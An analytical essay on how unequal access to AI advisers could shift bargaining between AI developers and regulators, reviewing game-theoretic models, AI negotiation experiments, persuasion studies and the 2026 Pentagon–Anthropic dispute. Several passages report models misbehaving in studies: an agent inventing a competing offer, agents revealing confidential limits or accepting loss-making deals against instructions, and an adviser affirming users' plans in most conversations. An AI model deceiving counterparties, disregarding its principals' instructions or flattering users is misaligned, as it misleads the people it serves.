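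The developer can still credibly say whether the right number is above or below 70. The regulator then orders the middle of the reported range, which is 85 days if the number is above 70 and 35 if it is below. A developer whose true figure is exactly 70 would like 60, which is equally far from both orders. It prefers 85 days if its figure is higher and 35 if it is lower, so it gains nothing by lying. If the developer wanted only 5 days fewer than the regulator, it could credibly distinguish three ranges. If it wanted 25 fewer, the regulator could learn nothing from what it said. The paper's general conclusion is that communication improves as interests become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplies a correct one, so the theorem stands.

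A stronger adviser would do little for the developer in this model. The developer already knows the truth, and better wording does not persuade a receiver who reasons perfectly about the developer's motives. Real officials do not reason perfectly, so persuasive drafting may matter more in practice.

A stronger adviser would help the regulator know more before it hears from the developer. Suppose the adviser studies audits in other industries and narrows the possible range from 100 days to 40. The developer, which wants 10 days fewer, can no longer say anything credible within that range, but the regulator can choose the middle and be at most 20 days off. With only the developer's word, it could be off by 35.

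Independent knowledge can also hurt the party that acquires it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies experts who can disclose information that the receiver can verify. If disclosure is costly for the experts, they may disclose less when the receiver has better outside information or consults additional experts, and the receiver can lose more from their silence than it gains from the new source. This does not happen in the paper's models when concealing or falsifying information is costly instead. A regulator that acquires a good adviser therefore has a reason to penalise developers for concealing records, rather than rely on them to compile and volunteer those records.

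### The right to decide and control over the decision

Suppose the developer offers to draft the technical annex of the audit rule. The regulator has the legal right to reject the draft, but it may not know enough to write a better one. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its model describes a superior and a subordinate, such as a company's board and its managers. A regulator reviewing the developer's draft is in a position similar to the superior's, even though it is not the developer's boss.

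In the model, the subordinate investigates a set of possible projects and learns what they are all worth with probability e. The superior investigates too, and learns the same with probability E. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If she fails, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because it gives her something and a blind choice of her own could turn out badly. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and c the fraction of B that she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

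E × B + (1 − E) × e × c × B

Suppose the regulator's favourite annex is worth 100 points to it, and the developer's favourite is worth 50 points to the regulator. The developer learns its options with probability 0.8 and the regulator with probability 0.3. The regulator can then expect 30 + 28 = 58 points, and it accepts the developer's draft unchanged 56% of the time. If a stronger adviser raises the regulator's probability of learning its options to 0.6, with no change in its legal powers, the regulator can expect 60 + 16 = 76 points and accepts the developer's draft unchanged only 32% of the time.

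The developer may then put less work into the draft, since the regulator is more likely to overrule it. If the developer's chance of learning its options falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the regulator can expect 70 points instead of 76. The regulator still gains in this example, but a subordinate can lose so much initiative that the superior does better by knowing less. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisations in their model keep superiors overloaded, because subordinates work harder when they expect little interference. A subordinate whose interests differ sharply from the superior's will also withhold information that would help her investigate.

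In another version of the model, the superior can start investigating only after she receives the proposal, and every day of delay costs money. The more urgent the decision, the less she checks before approving. A regulator with six weeks to agree on a long technical annex could easily approve text it has barely studied. A fast adviser would let the regulator's staff check much more of the annex before the deadline.

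The regulator is in a worse position if it has almost no expertise of its own. Nolan McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models a legislature that decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm has most of the knowledge about the effects of different policies, and the agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. In the model, outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers as policy becomes more complex.

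A stronger adviser could give the agency a second source of expertise, which McCarty's model rules out. It could explain a developer's safety tests, compare them with published research and suggest what to ask for next. It could not reveal the contents of internal records the developer has never shared. McCarty's model also predicts that when the agency and the firm want different things, the firm invests less in regulating itself, because it fears the agency will use those investments for its own ends. This is similar to the loss of initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model. A developer that expects the regulator to turn every internal safety test into a legal requirement might run fewer tests.

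These models do not imply that industry always wins. Moss and Carpenter treat regulatory capture (an industry's control over its own regulator) as a matter of degree. They find it hard to reconcile the old view, that powerful firms inevitably buy their regulators, with how regulation works today, particularly since the growth of health, safety and environmental rules.

### Help for friendly legislators

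The developer can also work through the legislature. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from the puzzle that lobbyists in the US Congress spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. That would be a strange way to change minds or buy votes, and the sums involved are also surprisingly small for buying votes. By one estimate the paper cites, farm groups gained votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their campaign contributions by only $180.

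Their explanation is that lobbying works mostly as a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues and has too little staff time to work on them all. A lobbyist specialises in a few, and gives allied legislators policy analysis, labour and political intelligence, such as head counts before a vote or forecasts of how opponents will react. The legislator's opinions stay the same, but progress on the lobbyist's issue takes her less effort, so she works on it more.

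How much more a legislator does on a lobbyist's issue depends on the kind of help the lobbyist gives. If the lobbyist writes a speech that she was going to give anyway, she can spend most of the time saved on other issues. If the lobbyist brings a promising idea for an amendment, she has to assign her own assistant to work out the details and find supporters, and other issues get less attention. Hall and Deardorff think the amendment is the more typical case. They compare it to a matching grant, which pays out only if the recipient also contributes.

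A stronger adviser would let a developer produce the subsidy with less work. The developer could give each of its allies a briefing about their own district, several versions of an amendment and answers to likely objections. It could not give them a seat on the right committee or their colleagues' trust, and the material achieves little without these. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change minds only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote will probably settle the matter and the result is in doubt. An adviser's skill at persuasion would matter most in those cases.

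Public-interest groups can subsidise legislators too, even if they have no campaign money to give, and many have a good reputation for accurate research. But Hall and Deardorff point out that richer groups can still pay for more analysis and more lobbyists. The result can favour richer groups without any legislator acting corruptly. If poorer groups or legislators' own staff had equally good advisers, they could catch up in analysis, but probably less in political intelligence, because much of it comes from personal contacts.

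The developer's allies in the legislature could also affect the audit talks directly. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, argue that interest groups subsidise legislators who intervene in an agency's decisions, and that an agency that ignores these legislators may face damaging investigations or sanctions. That risk would lower the government's disagreement payoff in the Nash example. If it falls from 30 to 20, each side again gets 50, even though the developer's own fallback and bargaining skill have not changed.

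### When the gap should matter

Advice has diminishing returns. In the earlier example, perfect knowledge of the developer's limit is worth only 20 points to the regulator. An adviser that is right nine times in ten already provides 16 of them, so a far stronger model could add at most 4. Aghion and Tirole also assume decreasing returns to investigation, meaning that a superior who has long searched without success is less likely to find the answer the next day.

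But a small improvement in advice can matter a lot if it changes a side's decision. Suppose the regulator believes there is only a one-in-four chance that the developer's limit is 80. Its safe choice is to propose 40, and it should ignore an adviser that disagrees unless the adviser's accuracy, q, is above 0.75. An adviser that is right 70% of the time therefore doesn't help, while one that is right 90% of the time raises the expected payoff from 40 to 46. A regulator with last year's model might get no benefit from it.

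Legal power can leave little for advice to influence. Suppose the government can impose a rule that gives it 70 points and leaves the developer with 20. Only 10 of the 100 points remain to bargain over, and raising the developer's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 gains it 1 point instead of 5. In a theory of bargaining by József Sákovics and a co-author, the agreement likewise depends on how the parties would resolve an open conflict. The US Commerce Secretary, for example, did not need Anthropic's agreement when he restricted access to its models in June 2026. Good advice could still help a government judge whether its order would survive in court. If it would not, the government's fallback is much weaker than it looks. Budgets also limit what advice can achieve, since a regulator that can pay for only one audit a year can't carry out two, however well it negotiates.

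Better advice on both sides can also enlarge the surplus. The regulator might care most about access to internal records, and the developer about who the auditor is. Two good advisers could find an agreement that gives each side what it values most. Suppose this raises the surplus from 100 to 120, but the developer has the better adviser and its weight rises to 0.6. With the original fallbacks, the developer gets 62 and the government gets 58, which is 3 more than it had before anyone used an adviser. At this weight, the government gains whenever the surplus grows beyond 112.5. The formula does not show whether advisers would find that much extra value. The points also don't measure the public's welfare, since a trade that suits both negotiators can still produce a rule that protects people poorly.

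The gap should therefore matter most when many possible agreements would suit both sides and neither side knows the other's limit. For it to matter this much, the useful clues must be in documents an adviser can read, and the stronger adviser must be good enough to change what its users propose. The weaker side must also lack other ways to catch up, such as taking more time, hiring experts or ordering the developer to hand over its records. The audit talks fit this description fairly well because they involve a technical text, a six-week deadline and a wide range of possible compromises. A dispute over a fee that a statute already sets would not fit it.

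In the audit talks, an adviser would also have more public evidence to study about the regulator than about the developer. The regulator's budget, past settlements and many of its officials' speeches are public, while the developer's launch plans and internal costs are mostly private. Even if both teams used the same model, the developer would probably learn more about the regulator's limits than the regulator would about the developer's.

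## Experiments in which stronger and weaker models bargain

The bargaining formula shows how a deal changes if a better adviser raises one side's weight, but it does not show that better models have that effect. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving buyers and sellers models of different strength and comparing the deals. In most of these experiments the models negotiate by themselves, which makes their contribution easier to isolate but leaves out the officials and company staff who would decide what to offer in the audit talks.

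### Anthropic's staff marketplace

The experiment closest to real trade is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company set up a marketplace in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. Each person had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales.

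The agents then traded on Slack without consulting their owners. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference, and they learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four. In the real market, one of the two all-Opus markets, agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and swapped them.

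The table below shows how results changed when a participant had Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
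| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so sellers represented by Opus gained about 22% of a typical price, and buyers it represented saved about 20%. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. In another, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing bidders pushed the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer negotiated.

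Anthropic points out that the price estimates come from completed sales, and that only the models, not the trading partners, were assigned at random. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the estimates overstate how well they haggled. The evidence that Opus agents sold more of the items on offer is weaker, because that result narrowly misses statistical significance.

Participants with the weaker model do not seem to have noticed their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the two sets of purchases and sales without knowing which was which. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, but 28 people are too few to tell whether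 that split reflects chance or a modest preference for Opus. The near-identical fairness ratings are better evidence that people missed the difference. Participants could also compare their results across four versions of the same market, which customers can rarely do.

Some participants asked for friendly agents, while others asked for hard bargaining. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or how much a buyer paid. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. When Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Anthropic notes that its findings are in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform.

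The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading cheap goods with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want people at work to see him as a haggler. Someone negotiating an audit rule would have more at stake and would probably read the result more closely. The experiment also compared a large and a small model of the same generation, whereas the regulator in the audit talks has an older model than the developer. The gap in ability between the regulator's model and the developer's could be larger or smaller than the gap in the experiment.

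### Simulated buyers and sellers

Simulations have no real owners or goods, but researchers can run thousands of them and know exactly what each deal is worth to each side. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models in an imaginary supply chain for *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

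When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it earned an average of $931. GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger model earned about 37% more as the seller, partly by holding out for longer. The next table adds negotiations in which both sides used the same model, and shows the buyer's share of the total profit.

| Seller's model | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini |
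|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 41.9% |

If both sides start with GPT-5.2 and only the buyer has to switch to GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the total profit falls by 2.7 percentage points. If only the seller has to switch, the seller's share falls by 14.4 points.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry in a simulated consumer market. Nine models haggled over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall and the much older GPT-3.5 the weakest. The choice of buyer model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, but the choice of seller model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

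They also estimated the financial cost of using a weaker model, with two copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline. Replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 cut the average sale price by about 14%, and replacing it with Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from Alibaba, cut it by about 7%. Replacing the buyer with either of these models raised the price by only 1% to 2%. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, found that every model did better as a seller than as a buyer, although models closed slightly fewer deals when selling.

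It is unclear why the seller's model matters so much. Private information alone doesn't explain it, because the buyer had that information in the supply-chain setting and the seller had it in the consumer-market setting. It is also unclear whether a regulator is more like a buyer or a seller. Like a buyer, a regulator wants something from the developer, but it doesn't pay and can sometimes require the developer to provide it.

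In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) examined whether some models consistently dominate others by having six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic play three bargaining games. In one game, a model proposes how to split a sum of money, and both sides get nothing if they cannot agree. As an example of a lopsided result, Ríos and colleagues cite the average payoff of 83.35 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini. In a game between a buyer and a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a strong seller but a weak buyer.

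GPT-4.1 mini bargained substantially worse than GPT-4.1, even though the two score similarly on general tests. Differences in general test scores may therefore be a poor guide to differences in negotiating ability, including between models from different companies. Liang and Xu found that Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's best model in their experiment, kept 27.3% of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9% as a seller, although the two were about equally good at finding deals with a large total profit.

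How users set up their agents can matter more than which model they choose. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from every extra round. In the negotiations involving GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share was about 67% when the buyer was the more patient side and about 26% when the seller was. This 40-point range is more than twice the 17-point change from swapping the two models between roles. It fits the theory that patience gives a bargainer a larger weight, but here patience is a number the user can type in. The aggressive instructions in Anthropic's marketplace had no such effect, perhaps because they changed an agent's tone but not what it was trying to maximise.

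Weaker models also make more basic mistakes. In the supply-chain experiment, the lowest tier of models agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the top tier never did. In the consumer market, buyers using the small Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their budgets in about 12% of cases, compared with under 3% for o3. Many buyer agents also revealed their budget when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price. A person who checks the figures before signing would catch most of these errors, but couldn't take back a budget the agent had already revealed.

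Newer models have superseded all the 2025 models in these experiments, including o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, so the measured effect sizes are poor estimates for the models of late 2026. The general pattern, that the stronger model gets the better deal, has appeared with models as old as GPT-3.5 and as recent as GPT-5.2, which is some reason to expect it to continue.

### Models that do not use their advantages

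Other experiments cast doubt on how strategic the models are. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model negotiate the price of a house, using four small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. The seller would accept $225,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. In an earlier experiment with the same house, people had typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. The models' typical prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500, and three of the four often revealed the seller's limit early, against instructions.

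Shah and colleagues then strengthened one side's position by giving it a better alternative or less time pressure. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides, the median price was $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and with GPT-4o-mini it was $225,000 in both cases. A good negotiator would ask for more when in a strong position. The o4-mini model also invented an alternative offer in 7% of its ordinary negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

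One study concludes that better models do not negotiate better. Its evidence is limited, because all four models it tested were small and none played against a stronger one. But the models' failure to use leverage matters for policy talks, where the best advice for a side may be that it can do without a deal.

Models other than the small ones from 2025 also fail in this way. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied bargaining over several issues at once, in which some agents were told what the other side cared about. The agents understood this information and took it into account early in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better terms. They often conceded what the other side wanted without asking for enough in return. This weakens the case that an adviser improves a deal by estimating the other side's limit, because the estimate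 helps only if somebody uses it well. In the audit talks, a person would be using it, and might do better than the agents did.

Opening offers strongly influenced the final terms in this experiment. Ríos and colleagues found the same when models played against copies of themselves. The correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that a higher first offer always came with a higher final price. A correlation doesn't prove that the first offer caused the final price, but Haiku's low asking price for the ruby fits the pattern. If the pattern also holds for legal texts, an adviser could help most before talks begin, when the two sides are deciding what to put in their first drafts.

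### People with an AI adviser

A strategic adviser leaves the decision to people, so its value depends on what they do with the advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving people help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In one game, an adviser recommended each move, and players could change or ignore the recommendation. In another, a coach commented on moves the players had drafted. In the third, a delegate could make moves for them without asking. Players could always choose to act without help.

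When the researchers asked people which kind of help they would want in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. But the adviser barely improved the results. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had achieved about 54% of the greatest possible gain from trade. Access to the adviser raised this by 0.6 percentage points, the coach by 2.6 and the delegate by 8.4. Even the delegate's effect is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

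Trades that began with the adviser's help created about 20% more value than trades that players in the same games devised alone. However, 28% of players never used it to make a proposal, and others changed or ignored its suggestions, often in favour of cautious trades that seemed fair. Time pressure made this worse, because players had only 60 seconds to make an offer and the model took about 10 seconds to produce its advice. Officials with six weeks would have time to study a recommendation, but their lawyers, managers and perhaps a minister would also have to approve it.

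Everyone in a group could use the same kind of help, so the experiment does not show what happens when only one side has an adviser. But it suggests that one side's AI can benefit the other. In games with delegates, the trades that players proposed by hand also created more value, and players who did not use AI gained an estimated 21.6% more. The stronger side's adviser might likewise find an audit arrangement that both sides prefer, though the developer could still take most of the gain.

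People can also think highly of advice that has no detectable effect on their decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment with 572 participants. Those making the decision entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They rated the AI's advice as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advice. They pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences were not statistically significant.

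One explanation is that the model mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. But the figures it suggested to participants averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An adviser that behaved like this in the audit talks would make a team more confident in its existing position. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether officials would take useful advice, because participants were deciding a question of values rather than a question of fact, such as whether a draft rule has a loophole.

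People who use AI openly may also get worse deals. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) studied 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled some players as human and others as AI, but all of them were human. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the loss came from worse terms in deals that included them. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, in their first proposals they offered an average of 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

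The penalty was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. A small charity that sends an AI agent to talks because it cannot afford a negotiator could therefore face the penalty too. A team that only consults an adviser in private would probably avoid it, since its opponents would still be dealing with people. If public bodies have to disclose their use of AI and companies don't, only the public bodies could end up facing the penalty. But the experiment did not test how people react to a human negotiator who has consulted an AI.

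### Persuading people directly

A developer could also use AI to persuade people outside the talks, such as voters, journalists and legislators. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which either an AI or a human tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. The study came from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In the experiments on political opinion, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. The models included ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

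The table below shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
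| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, using the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the policies they expected to argue best. During the coaching they could read the AI's instructions, practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, much as a negotiator might use a strategic adviser before a meeting. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from zero.

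The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can provide in a short time. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A developer's negotiator could not reproduce this advantage in a meeting about the audit rule by rehearsing with a better model, because everyone there speaks at human speed. A company could use it more easily in online conversations with thousands of voters.

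Persuasion also affected what people did with their money. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. A conversation with an AI did not increase donations in the malaria experiment, but that AI had instructions to give advice, while the one in the fundraising experiment was used to raise money. A model's influence depends heavily on what its user has told it to do.

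Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could depend on access to the most powerful AI. But their main results compare AI with people and pool several models, so they do not show how much a campaign would gain by having this year's model when its opponent has last year's. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Officials who work on AI regulation know their subject well and hear from several sides, so they would probably be harder to persuade than most participants.

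### From these experiments to AI policy

Most of these experiments involve a single price or a sum to divide, whereas an audit rule has dozens of clauses. Having more issues to negotiate gives both sides more ways to gain, but also more ways to give something away without noticing. The agents that conceded too much despite having accurate information about their opponents' priorities were bargaining over several issues. A better model could therefore provide a larger advantage in policy talks than in a market, or none if its users cannot turn its analysis into offers.

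Developers and regulators also deal with each other for years, whereas a seller in a simulation can take everything it can get because it will never meet the buyer again. A developer that exploits a carelessly drafted clause may face a more suspicious regulator in the next round of talks. That risk should limit how hard the stronger side pushes, provided the weaker side eventually finds out it was exploited.

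When talks fail in the supply-chain experiment, both sides get nothing. A government whose talks fail may still be able to use its legal power to impose a rule, open an investigation or restrict a product. An adviser that overlooked this kind of leverage, as the small OpenAI models did with the house, would be of little use to a regulator.

A policy's results also take years to appear. A seller knows at once what a bicycle sold for, but a weakness in an audit rule may stay hidden until an auditor misses something important.

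The finding most likely to carry over to AI policy is that the side with the weaker model does not notice its disadvantage. The marketplace provides only modest evidence for this, but a disadvantage is much harder to see in policy talks. Anthropic's employees could compare four versions of the same market within days, while a regulator signs one agreement and never sees the one it would have reached with a better adviser. The direction of the price effect may also carry over, but a gain of $2.68 on a $12 item is no basis for estimating how many inspections a developer could avoid.

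An experiment with human officials could test both findings. Researchers would pair staff from regulators with people who have done policy work for companies, and have each pair negotiate a mock audit rule of about a dozen clauses over two weeks. Each person would get a confidential sheet showing how many points every possible clause is worth to their side, and how many they would get if the talks failed. All the company negotiators would use the newest available model. Half of the regulators, chosen at random, would use the same model, and the other half would use one released about three and a half months earlier, which is the lag in the Mythos case. The two models would look identical on screen.

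The main result would be the difference in points between the two groups of regulators. If scores have a standard deviation of about 10 points across pairs, 126 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Before anyone saw the scores, the regulators would rate the fairness of their agreement, estimate their own score and guess which model they had used. The same pairs would then negotiate a second rule, so that any loss of trust could have an effect. In half of the pairs, the regulator could impose a basic rule without the company's consent.

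Two weeks is too short to observe a rule's long-term effects, but a separate team of lawyers could spend a day trying to evade each signed text and count the loopholes they found. If the regulators with the older model scored lower, left more loopholes and were just as satisfied as the others, public bodies could not be expected to detect the problem of unequal access on their own. If the two groups scored about the same, a lag of a few months would matter much less for negotiations than the marketplace results suggest.

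## How developers and governments bargained over frontier models in 2026

In most of the bargaining experiments, each side could only propose terms and hope the other accepted. In 2026, the US government could also end a contract or restrict a model without the AI developer's consent. Although the developers had the strongest models in the world all year, their bargaining position worsened both times officials issued a formal order. They got their easiest terms in September, when the administration preferred not to regulate them.

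### The Pentagon and Anthropic's contract terms

The year's first dispute was over how the US military could use Claude. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, which would have removed both prohibitions. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the later court opinion.

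Each side knew what the other wanted because they were arguing over a written clause. Anthropic knew far more about how Claude worked, but the department had its own experience of using it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department later told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from one agency's researchers, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations.

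Anthropic's bargaining power came from its right to refuse the new terms. The department could give up the contract and buy from a competitor, or it could use two procurement laws to exclude Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Hegseth invoked both laws on 3 March. Three days later, his chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using them in their work for the department.

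After the talks failed, the Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic kept its prohibitions but lost the customer. The designation cost Anthropic more than an ordinary cancelled contract would have, because it also affected sales to other defence suppliers. But Anthropic could afford the loss. The appeals court noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

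Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and called the government's record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

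On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even if Anthropic had good motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now use the label against any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. The ruling applies to defence work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

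Anthropic's technical knowledge helped it less than one might expect. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but Anthropic still lost because the majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to Steptoe, the court required only that Hegseth's decision be reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved.

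The court's timetable also favoured the Pentagon. In April the judges refused to pause the designation while they considered the case (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude therefore expired on 2 September, 23 days before the court ruled.

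Anthropic may still win. It has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged them to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer is more cautious, saying that such petitions are generally unlikely to succeed but that this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflicting decision in California.

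### Project Glasswing

In April, with the lawsuits under way, Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to operators of critical systems so they could repair those flaws before attackers had anything comparable. It also committed $100 million to help them.

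According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator could have required Glasswing's limited release or prevented a wider one. The European Union could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August, and the disclosure laws in California and New York don't let officials stop a release. Because Anthropic didn't have to outbargain anyone to get the policy it wanted, Glasswing is poor evidence for the value of a strategic adviser.

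Glasswing affected the bargaining that followed. O'Brien reports that US officials grew more worried about advanced models after Anthropic warned them what Mythos could do. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Two months later, the government restricted the company's next models. A developer that expects this response has a reason to say less next time. Similarly, experts in the disclosure models of Kartik and colleagues withhold information when sharing it has drawbacks for them. Anthropic may not have miscalculated, though, since it had itself called for stronger safeguards and might have been willing to accept more scrutiny in order to give the warning.

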